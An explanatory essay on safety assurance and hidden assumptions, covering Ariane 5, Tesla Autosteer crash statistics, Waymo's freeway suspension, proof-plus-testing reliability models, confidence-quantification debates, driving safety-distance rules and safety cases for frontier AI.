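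Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also wants prompts to set limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the configuration is wrong, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may mislead the model.

### Ariane 5's first flight

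On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds into its launch sequence, broke up and exploded. Its guidance depended on a unit that measured position and movement. Engineers had reused this unit from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one piece of reasoning about a number in the unit's software.

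The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as quickly as Ariane 4. The value became too large, the conversion failed and the unit shut down, as its designers had specified for any such error. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

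The calculation helped to align the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it continued for a while after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need the calculation after lift-off, but the engineers kept the feature so that the two rockets would share the same software.

The designers knew that conversions could fail, and they protected four of the seven values they identified as at risk. To save computing time, they left the other three unprotected, judging that each was either physically limited or far below the maximum. That was true of this value on Ariane 4. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody checked whether it also held for Ariane 5.

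The assumption was only partly hidden. Several organisations had agreed to it, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code. The Board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, although nobody had intended this.

Testing could have exposed the error, but when engineers tested the complete guidance system on the ground, they simulated the units' output instead of using the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The corrective actions in ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* include a plan to run real trajectories on the unit's electronics.

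Ariane 4's flight record was good evidence about the software on Ariane 4's trajectory. It included no flights at Ariane 5's speeds, so even a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the error. Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for an identical operational profile looks much less pedantic here than for an ordinary software product.

The Ariane 5 accident is also one of the better arguments for writing assumptions down. A proof that the conversion could never fail would have required a stated maximum horizontal speed, which an engineer could have checked against the planned trajectory in minutes. But the specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, so whoever wrote the proof would have accepted Ariane 4's limit.

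### Tesla's Autosteer

In January 2017, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reported that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag had fallen by about 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane. Tesla repeatedly cited the figure in its defence, according to the car website The Drive.

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. To separate the miles driven before Autosteer was installed from those driven after, NHTSA needed each car's mileage at installation. *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (Quality Control Systems Corp., 2019) found that this figure appeared to be missing for more than half of the cars. NHTSA had left out the miles it could not assign to either period, and most of those miles were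 in cars with little recorded driving before Autosteer.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how missing mileage can make crash rates appear to improve when they haven't. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles before Autosteer and 10 million after, with 10 airbag crashes in each period, so Autosteer has made no difference. Now suppose 4 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data, but none of the crashes. The earlier rate appears to be 10 crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million, while the later rate is still 1 per million. An analyst who ignored the missing miles would report a 40% reduction in the crash rate.

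Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer for cars with complete mileage records. This does not show that Autosteer was dangerous, because those cars were a minority that may have differed from the rest, and the consultants expressed doubt about the data. Their study draws no conclusion about how safe Autopilot is (Claims Journal, 2019).

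NHTSA's comparison also assumed that everything else stayed the same. The Drive points to automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which a US insurance institute had found to cut frontal crashes by 40%. If some cars gained these features at about the same time as Autosteer, the comparison would mix their effect with Autosteer's.

Nobody outside NHTSA could check this in 2017, because the agency had published the result without the data or an adequate account of the method. Randy Whitfield of Quality Control Systems asked for the data under freedom-of-information law. NHTSA refused, Whitfield sued, and the agency released the data in November 2018. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Claims Journal that NHTSA was overworked and that its "back of the envelope calculation" had probably gained more importance than anyone intended.

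The assumption about missing miles was easy to state and check. Whitfield could check it from the data, without access to the cars or Tesla's software. If NHTSA had published one sentence saying how many cars lacked a mileage reading, readers would have had a reason to doubt the 40% from the first day.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the strongest safety records of any AI system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is easily long enough to support a claim about injuries.

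On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo complied and also paused freeway driving elsewhere, but its cars continued to drive on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its operating areas.

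The suspension does not refute the crash comparison. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents would not have added any injury crashes to the figures. The comparison is an average over all the miles driven, so a serious problem in a rare situation can leave it almost unchanged.

Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If 1 mile in 1,000 went through a freeway work zone, and the cars crashed there at 20 times the average human rate, their total over the same distance would be 0.999 × 18 + 0.001 × 2,000, or about 20. Waymo could still report 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though its cars were a real danger to road workers.

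An injury count is also a narrow test oracle because it includes a car that hits a worker but not one that drives past the cones and stops in time. The DMV was judging what might happen next, so it could reasonably use events that had hurt nobody.

People might assume from Waymo's figures that a car with an excellent average record will cope with each kind of road. That assumption failed, but Waymo's comparison is valid without it. The company and the DMV also had some warning. After similar incidents on 18 May, the DMV had restricted the cars and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the incidents continued. Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that November's halt was the second of the year. Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a software repair may not work applies here.

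### Why the failures can't be counted

Cases like these, including the Nimrod fire, can't show whether stated or hidden assumptions fail more often, because investigators look only at systems that went wrong. Comparing the failure rates would also require knowing how many assumptions of each kind held.

For example, suppose an industry relies on 900 stated assumptions and 100 hidden ones, and 9 of the stated ones and 3 of the hidden ones prove false. The hidden assumptions would have failed three times as often, at 3% against 1%. But three-quarters of the failures would involve a stated assumption, so a reader of the accident reports might wrongly conclude that writing assumptions down does no good.

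Accident investigations produce almost no evidence of the main benefit claimed for written assumptions, which is that a reviewer can test one, find that it is false and have the design changed. When that happens, there is no accident and usually no public report. Hindsight also biases investigations, because once an investigator has found the missing condition, it tends to look like something that anyone should have listed.

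In the table, "checked" refers to checks made before the failure came to light.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Written down? | Checked? | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle (*Challenger*) | Seal erosion would be no worse than on earlier flights | Yes, as a "safety factor of three" | Only against past flights and a cutting test | Loss of the vehicle and crew |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots would recognise the fault and respond at once | Yes, and in the regulator's guidance | Yes, but without the alerts that a real fault causes | Two crashes |
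| Anthropic's hacking tests | The models had no internet access | Yes, in the prompts | No | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Ariane 5 | A speed-related value would fit in 16 bits | Agreed, but buried in the documents | Not for Ariane 5's trajectory | Loss of the rocket |
| Tesla's Autosteer | Miles with no clear date could be left out | No | Not until outsiders obtained the data | A lawsuit and a reanalysis |
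| Waymo on freeways | A good average record extends to freeway work zones | No, and the crash comparison doesn't need it | In part, after the incidents in May | Further incidents on public roads |

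## Combining a proof with test results

Ariane 5's reviewers missed the speed assumption in the documents, but a ground test with the real guidance unit would have exposed it. One kind of evidence can make up for a weakness in another, so safety engineers sometimes support the same claim with two separate arguments. They call this a two-legged argument.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, report that the safety case for Sizewell B's main protection software had two legs, and that a British defence standard suggested using a proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other. A proof covers every input, but it shows only that a program matches its specification, which may be wrong. Testers can judge the program by what its users need, so they may notice an error in the specification. The proof can support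 claims that would take far too many tests to establish by testing.

A second leg might also overcome a limit on testing. Suppose that after about 4,600 failure-free demands, an assessor has 1% doubt that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, provided the test's assumptions hold. If the assessor also has 1% doubt about those assumptions, the total doubt could be 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01, or about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the doubt about the assumptions, as with the shuttle's trip record. A proof might help, since it doesn't depend on the operational profile.

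If two legs were independent, an assessor could multiply the doubts, so two that each gave 90% confidence would together give 99%. Bloomfield and Littlewood thought real legs were unlikely to be independent. For example, a proof and a test of the same program often share a specification.

### One specification behind both legs

Littlewood and Wright built a probability model to find out how much a shared specification matters. It has five main variables:

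- whether the specification is correct
- whether the test oracle is correct
- whether the proof succeeds
- whether the tests show any failures
- the program's true pfd, which nobody can observe directly

The claim is that the probability of failure on demand is no more than 1 in 1,000, and the evidence is a successful proof and 4,602 demands without a failure. In the model, an error in the specification can make an error in the oracle more likely. Two of its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong, and the tests never show a failure if the oracle is wrong.

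In one example, an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the specification is wrong. The expert gives the program a 50% chance of never failing if the specification is right and 20% if it is wrong. Programs that can fail have an average probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000. The proof is never wrong when the specification is right.

Of 1,000 programs that fit these beliefs, the specification would be right for 800. The proof would accept the 400 of these that never fail and reject the other 400. The specification would be wrong for the remaining 200 programs, and the proof would accept them all, including 160 faulty ones. Whether those 160 are caught depends on the tests.

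| | Oracle right when the specification is wrong | Oracle wrong too |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs that pass the tests | 28.5 | 160 |
| Passing programs with a pfd above 1 in 1,000 | 0.105 | 58.9 |
| All programs that pass both legs | 468.5 | 600 |
| Doubt about the claim | 0.00022 | 0.098 |

The doubt is more than 400 times as great in the right-hand column, although the specification is equally likely to be wrong in both columns. An assessor who asks only how reliable each leg is would miss this difference.

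In the most favourable case that Littlewood and Wright describe, the doubt is about 0.12 with either leg alone and 0.045 with both, a fall of almost two-thirds. Multiplying the doubts as if the legs were independent would have given 0.014.

However, the beliefs behind this case are odd, because the expert gives the oracle a 71% chance of being right if the specification is wrong, but only a 38% chance if the specification is right. The paper describes the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle as positive, but its printed probabilities imply a negative one. With a positive association of the same size, the paper's formula gives a doubt of about 0.091, so the second leg would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

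Another set of examples uses a positive association throughout, and in these the second leg helps even less.

| Chance that the specification is right (same for the oracle) | Doubt with proof alone | Doubt with tests alone | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Developers who want stronger evidence from the tests could ask people who have not seen the formal specification to write the test oracle from the users' original requirements. That would not help if the requirements were wrong.

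### When a successful proof lowers confidence

A reactor with two shutdown systems, either of which can stop it, is at least as likely to shut down as it would be with the better one alone. Littlewood and Wright similarly expected an argument with two legs, a proof and test results, to give at least as much confidence as the stronger leg alone. But a computer search found an exception, in which the evidence is a successful proof and 10,006 tests without a failure.

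| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof | 96.6% |
| Clean tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

The expert in this example is almost certain that the specification is right, but gives the program less than a 1% chance of being free of faults. If the specification is right, the proof will fail for nearly every faulty program, so it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding. In the model, the proof always succeeds if the specification is wrong. Success is therefore more than 100 times as likely with a wrong specification as with a right one.

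When the proof succeeds, the expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believes that a wrong specification almost always comes with a wrong oracle, so a wrong specification would also explain why the tests found no failures. Faulty programs written to a wrong specification fail on about 80% of demands on average, so most of the new doubt about the specification becomes doubt about the claim.

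Littlewood and Wright question whether any real expert would hold such beliefs, and they present the case as a possibility, not a prediction. But a milder version of the expert's reaction is sensible. IronFleet's build program reported success whenever the prover crashed, and an engineer who had expected the proof to fail would have had good reason to investigate a reported success.

The search found no case in which clean tests lowered confidence after a successful proof had raised it. But it found a case in which 19,921 clean tests raised confidence only from 67.018% to 67.025%. All these results also assume that the tests match the operational profile perfectly.

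### A tested channel and a possibly perfect one

Engineers can also build two separate protection systems, known as channels, and use different evidence for each. Sizewell B's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler hard-wired system can shut down the reactor if the main one fails to.

Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's show that separately written programs often fail together, so multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities can underestimate the chance that both fail. If one channel fails on a demand, the other is more likely to fail on it too, because some demands are harder than others.

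Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this problem when one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. They use the probability pA that the complex channel A fails on a demand, and the probability pB that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

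1. If B is perfect, the system as a whole cannot fail.
2. If B is not perfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does.
3. B is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, so its imperfection gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

If testing supports a pfd of 0.001 for A, and there is a 0.01 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence by testing the whole system would take about 300,000 failure-free demands.

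If "perfect" meant only "proved", the first step would not hold, because B could match a wrong specification exactly and still fail. A proof is evidence that B is perfect, and it lowers pB by an amount the assessor has to judge. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience estimating this probability. The faults that researchers found around proved compilers and servers are a reason to choose a value towards 1 in 100, the cautious end, although a shutdown channel should be much simpler than a compiler.

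The two channels may also share a fault, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for such faults and suggest 0.00001, the lowest figure that UK nuclear guidance recommends claiming for them. The total is then about 0.00002. Making channel A ten times as reliable would reduce the total only to 0.000011, because the shared faults would remain.

A shared fault can defeat a backup, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer did not pass on its warnings to the crew unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The main system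 and the backup both failed because the design assumed that the computers could correctly determine which of them was healthier.

The hospital shuttle could have a similar weakness. Its developers might add a simple, proved emergency-stop controller to back up the tested driving software, but both would depend on the same tyres and wet road.

### Uncertainty about both channels

In practice, assessors don't know pA or pB exactly, and they may be wrong about both for the same reason. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, give bounds that hold however closely the two doubts are related. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% sure that pB is below 1 in 100. The assessor can multiply the two limits and add the two 5% doubts, and so be at least 90% sure that the system's pfd is below 1 in 10 million.

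The same beliefs also allow a 5% chance that the system will fail on the next demand, because in the worst case the two doubts coincide, leaving a 5% chance that both channels are useless. A safety case would sound extremely reassuring if it quoted only the first result and alarming if it quoted only the second.

The gap narrows if the assessor can rule out the worst values. If pA is certainly below 1 in 1,000 and pB is certainly below 1 in 10, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1 in 100,000. A modest but certain limit is therefore more useful here than a much stronger claim held with 95% confidence. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, a later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

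### Conservative Bayesian inference

A proof can also give assessors a starting point for interpreting tests of the same program. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, rather than having to choose a complete prior. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) treats such calculations as special cases of a more general mathematical problem, and its intended uses include reactor protection and driverless vehicles.

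*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a version that starts from the assessor's confidence that a program has no faults at all. Let p be this confidence, and let q be the pfd if the program does have faults. After r demands without a failure, the chance that the next m demands will also be free of failures is:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ʳ]

The calculation uses the value of q that gives the lowest result, so the assessor doesn't have to choose one. The table compares two assessors who have each seen 1,000 demands without a failure. One is 90% sure that there are no faults. The other has no prior knowledge and uses Littlewood and Strigini's rule, t₀/(t₀ + t).

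| Future demands | Chance of no failure, with no prior knowledge | Lowest chance, if 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 92.7% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90.5% |

For 10,000 future demands, the least favourable probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 1 in 4,000. A program with a much higher pfd would probably have failed during the tests, and one with a much lower pfd would probably survive the next 10,000 demands.

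The prediction depends mostly on the assessor's prior confidence that the program has no faults. This confidence keeps the prediction from falling below 90%, however far ahead the assessor looks, because a program without faults never fails. A proof can therefore support long-term claims that testing alone cannot, but the long-term prediction is hardly better than the assessor's opinion of the proof. If the assessor had been only 50% sure that there were no faults, the last figure in the table would be about 52%.

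These calculations still assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax this assumption and find that an assessor needs some minimum confidence before testing begins. Without it, clean results eventually reduce confidence, for a reason similar to why 30,000 clean shuttle trips suggested that the test was faulty. A proof is one possible source of that initial confidence.

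Salako and Zhao also describe situations in which a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. A mixture of successes and failures shows that not every result is a copy of the one before. But each failure still greatly increases the amount of further testing needed to support a claim, and would disprove any claim that the program had no faults.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

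Safety cases usually contain many claims, and researchers have proposed ways to combine the confidence in each claim into a figure for the whole argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 of these techniques for NASA. They took the inventors' examples, changed some of the inputs and looked for implausible results. They found counterexamples to nine techniques and had no suitable example for the other three.

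Good evidence for most claims can hide weak evidence for another, and this is a common problem. Suppose a technique averages the confidence in 20 claims, one for each hazard. If 19 claims have 99% confidence and the last has 5%, the average is about 94%. A regulator who looked only at the average might approve a system with an uncontrolled hazard.

Averages can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

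Another technique barely responded to doubt about whether the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from about 90.0% to 86.4%.

The inventors had mostly supported each technique with a single worked example. Only two groups had collected data from people. One asked 31 master's students to judge arguments, but used the same answers to set up the technique and to assess it. The other surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but their opinions don't show whether it would. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such techniques need further validation before anyone recommends them as part of the basis for approving a critical system.

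### Bloomfield and Rushby's reply

Bloomfield and Rushby answered these counterexamples in December 2025 with a new way to calculate confidence for Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases. Assessors first look for reasons the argument might fail and check that its logic is sound. They calculate confidence only if the argument passes.

This order deals with the hidden gap. Assessors would not accept as true a claim with 5% confidence, so they would reject the argument before anyone calculated an average. They would reject a hazard list with 0.01% confidence for the same reason.

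Assurance 2.0 also separates the conditions of each step from the evidence for it, stating them in what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sideclaim. If a developer uses test results to argue that a program contains no unreachable code, the sideclaim might be that testers must measure coverage on the code that actually runs, not the source code. In an argument about hazards, it would be that the list of hazards is complete. Assessors multiply the confidence from the evidence by their confidence in the sideclaim, so doubt about a condition always lowers the result. For example, 90% confidence from the evidence and 85% confidence in the sideclaim give 76.5%.

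The new method has different rules for evidence depending on the kind of argument. For example, two tests that could each reveal the same fault support a claim differently from two tests of separate components. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the main rules to three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about how they depend on each other | Add the doubts | 55% |
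| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply the conditional confidences (90%, 89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| The evidence for one covers everything the others do | Take the highest confidence | 90% |
| Each gives independent evidence for the whole conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

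Bloomfield and Rushby dropped the first two rules for general use, partly because under either rule a second, independent source of evidence would lower confidence instead of raising it. They still recommend simple multiplication in some cases, such as the plan for responding to a new cyberattack, in which each probability is conditional on the success of the previous step.

Depending on the rule, the same three confidences in the table can give anything from 55% to 99.7%. Assessors have to choose a rule by judging how the claims are related. Multiplying the doubts would be a mistake for a proof and tests that share a specification. With a doubt of 0.12 from each leg, multiplying gives a combined doubt of 0.014, while Littlewood and Wright's model gave 0.045 even with unusually favourable beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a detailed probability model like that one when claims depend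 on each other in complicated ways.

Their treatment of sideclaims can also be too harsh. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated code analysis gives 90%. Multiplying the two doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves a doubt of 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. But the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are independent and sufficient, which reduces confidence to about 89.5%, less than testing alone gave. If the only doubt is about independence, the worst possibility is that the analysis adds nothing, so confidence should be at least 95%.

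Bloomfield and Rushby dismiss as contrived the example in which an author splits one claim into ten. A better answer is available in their method, which lets assessors weight each claim by its share of the risk. If the first claim has half the weight, each of its ten parts has a twentieth, and the average stays at 72.5%. The assessors still have to choose the weights, and they can't weight a hazard that nobody has listed. Doubt about missing hazards has to go into the sideclaim, where someone must estimate it as a number.

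The reply therefore works against the specific counterexamples only if people reliably reject unsound arguments before they start calculating. Even the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell how many gaps they had missed. A calculation made after such a review will include any false claim the reviewers accepted, at whatever confidence they gave it.

The two sides disagree less about how to use the numbers. Graydon and Holloway object mainly to relying on them to approve a critical system. Bloomfield and Rushby use them to supplement the logical review, by comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would be worth gathering. An assessor can learn from comparing arguments this way even if every figure is rough. But Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with mathematical reasoning and worked examples, not the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon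 and Holloway had asked for.

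## How safety cases record, challenge and monitor assumptions

An assumption that passes a review can become false a month later, when the tyres wear down or the developer installs new software. Safety engineers therefore keep working on assumptions for as long as a system is in use. Details differ between industries, but the practice usually has five steps:

1. Record the assumption, its limits and the claims that depend on it.
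2. Name its defeaters, which are specific reasons why it might fail.
3. Gather evidence about each defeater.
4. Monitor the assumption while the system is in use.
5. Withdraw the dependent claims if the assumption fails.

### The shuttle's brakes

The hospital shuttle's developers wrote that it brakes at 4 m/s² or more. A more useful record would add the roads, load and tyres for which this holds, and the braking rate below which the guarantee fails. At 5 m/s, the shuttle has 3.5 m left to stop once the brakes act, so it must brake at a minimum of 25/(2 × 3.5), or about 3.57 m/s². The assumed 4 m/s² therefore leaves a margin of about 0.43 m/s².

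Next they would ask what could use up the margin. Ice, worn tyres and a full load are obvious causes, but a slope is easier to overlook. On a downhill gradient of 1 in 20, gravity cancels about 0.49 m/s² of braking. A shuttle that brakes at exactly 4 m/s² on level ground would stop about 6 cm too far on that slope.

The developers could test the brakes on the site's steepest slope when it is wet, with a full load and tyres at the wear limit. If the shuttle decelerated at 3.57 m/s² or more in all of 300 stops, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of a weaker stop in those conditions at 1%. These tests don't cover ice, so the developers might forbid the shuttle to run in freezing weather, which would add the assumption that somebody checks the temperature.

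The brakes are hard to monitor because a log of ordinary stops, at perhaps 1 m/s², is little evidence of how hard the shuttle can brake. The operator could instead make one emergency stop on a test strip each morning, and the shuttle's software could estimate the road's grip during the day.

Suppose the test one November morning gives a deceleration of 3 m/s². The operator has to withdraw the claim that the shuttle can stop within 6 m from 5 m/s, but can replace it with a weaker claim. The next table gives the highest speed, rounded down, at which the shuttle can still stop within 6 m for a stationary object.

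| Braking available | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 5.2 m/s |
| 3 m/s² | 4.6 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 4.0 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 3.0 m/s |

The shuttle can keep running at 4.6 m/s until a mechanic has replaced the tyres and repeated the test.

The operator could also look for assumptions missing from the list, such as the one about pedestrians, by measuring the gap left after each emergency stop. The proof predicts a gap of at least 0.37 m when the shuttle first detects an object 6 m away. If the gaps are often smaller even though the speed, detection time and brakes all meet their limits, the model must be missing something, and the operator can discover this without having thought of pedestrians.

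### Safe following distances

The shuttle's proof is a simple relative of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the driving rules that Manheim used in arguing for provably safe cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published them in 2017. One rule gives the distance a car must keep from the car ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

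Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. If the formula gives a negative number, the rule sets the distance to zero.

The table shows the result for two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and acceleration of up to 2 m/s².

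| Follower's minimum braking | Maximum braking of car ahead | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 70.5 m |

The same proof applies to every row, but the distance in the last row is more than three times the distance in the first. If engineers choose cautious values, the car will leave long gaps and other drivers will move into them.

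Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, examined these values with Beth Osyk and Jack Weast in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They pointed out that braking depends on the slope, the road surface and the state of the vehicle, all of which can change during a single stop. A car that allowed for the worst case of all these conditions might have to drive too cautiously to be of much use, and in some situations even that would not guarantee safety.

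They also extended the formula to cover collisions that happen before both vehicles have stopped, because the original compares only where the two vehicles stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s follows a lorry at 20 m/s, and the lorry starts braking at 3 m/s². The car reacts in 0.5 s without accelerating, then brakes at 8 m/s². The original formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 m. During the half second before the car brakes, it covers 15 m and the lorry covers 9.6 m, so the car hits the lorry before its brakes act. The car needs a gap of about 18.6 m to avoid a collision.

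This error can't occur if the engineers assume that the vehicle ahead brakes at least as hard as the follower. With a cautious 8 m/s² for the lorry, the formula gives about 46 m, which is ample. The error appears only when an engineer replaces the cautious value with an accurate one, which corrects a stated assumption but breaks another that is not stated in the formula.

Road data can help engineers choose the values. They might record the braking of other cars and set B to the hardest stop in the data. If the next stop comes from the same distribution as the n recorded stops, the chance that it is harder than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1). With 10,000 recorded stops and a fleet that encounters 1,000 braking cars a day, engineers could expect a car to brake harder than B about once every ten days. So the "maximum" in the proof, like the shuttle's minimum braking rate, is an estimate of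 a rare extreme based on data. Engineers can test it by counting how often cars around the fleet brake harder than B. If this happens much more than once in 10,000 stops, the original data did not represent the roads where the fleet now drives.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses a different weakness, which is that developers may forget to make an assumption. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should include for common situations, such as how hard a car ahead might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. Developers and regulators choose the numbers. Such a list would have helped the shuttle's developers, because an empty row for pedestrian speed would have been hard to miss. But the standard concentrates on other road users, so it would not have helped them notice missing assumptions about slopes or worn tyres on their own vehicle.

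### Indicators of a false claim

Koopman was the main drafter of UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Under the standard, developers write a safety case and keep it up to date. They also choose safety performance indicators, each of which links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the developers have evidence that the claim is false and must find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if a Waymo car drives into a closed work zone, that is evidence against the claim that it recognises work zones, however good Waymo's overall injury record is.

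Indicators can give a much earlier warning than crash counts. In the shuttle example with invented figures, the total risk was 136 collisions per million trips, or about one every 147 days at 50 trips a day. If, for every collision, there were 50 emergency stops with too small a gap, the operator would see one of these stops about every three days. But the ratio of 50 to 1 is another assumption, and some dangerous failures happen without minor warnings first.

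An indicator on a broad claim can also detect assumptions that nobody listed, as the gap measurement did for the shuttle. Developers need both this kind of indicator and narrower ones, such as an indicator on the brakes alone, which can't detect unlisted assumptions but helps a mechanic find what to repair.

### Borrowing safety cases for AI

In about 2024, AI researchers began to adapt safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that these researchers adopted the name but left out much of the practice. In other industries, engineers start a safety case during design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly argue, after training is over, that tests found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions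 made throughout their development, not just because test flights end without a crash.

Safety arguments written late may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken. In one published template, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between, so whatever assumption makes the evidence sufficient stays hidden. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* used an example from the same template to calculate the effect of doubts on a claim about cyberattacks.

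The comparison with aircraft has a limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* stresses that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so some evidence has to come late. But developers can still base safety arguments on earlier decisions. Feakins and colleagues suggest, for example, changing a model's training to limit its ability to help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

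*A Structured Approach* also offers a vocabulary for AI safety cases, with three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence. The families of evidence are formal methods, model-based evidence, test results, operating records, comparisons, expert judgement and studies of a model's internal workings, and one safety case can use several of them. The labels can help a reviewer decide what to ask. For example, a comparative argument is meant to show that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. *A Structured Approach* notes that many of the systems used as baselines were never formally certified, so a reviewer who recognises this type of argument should ask how safe the old system was.

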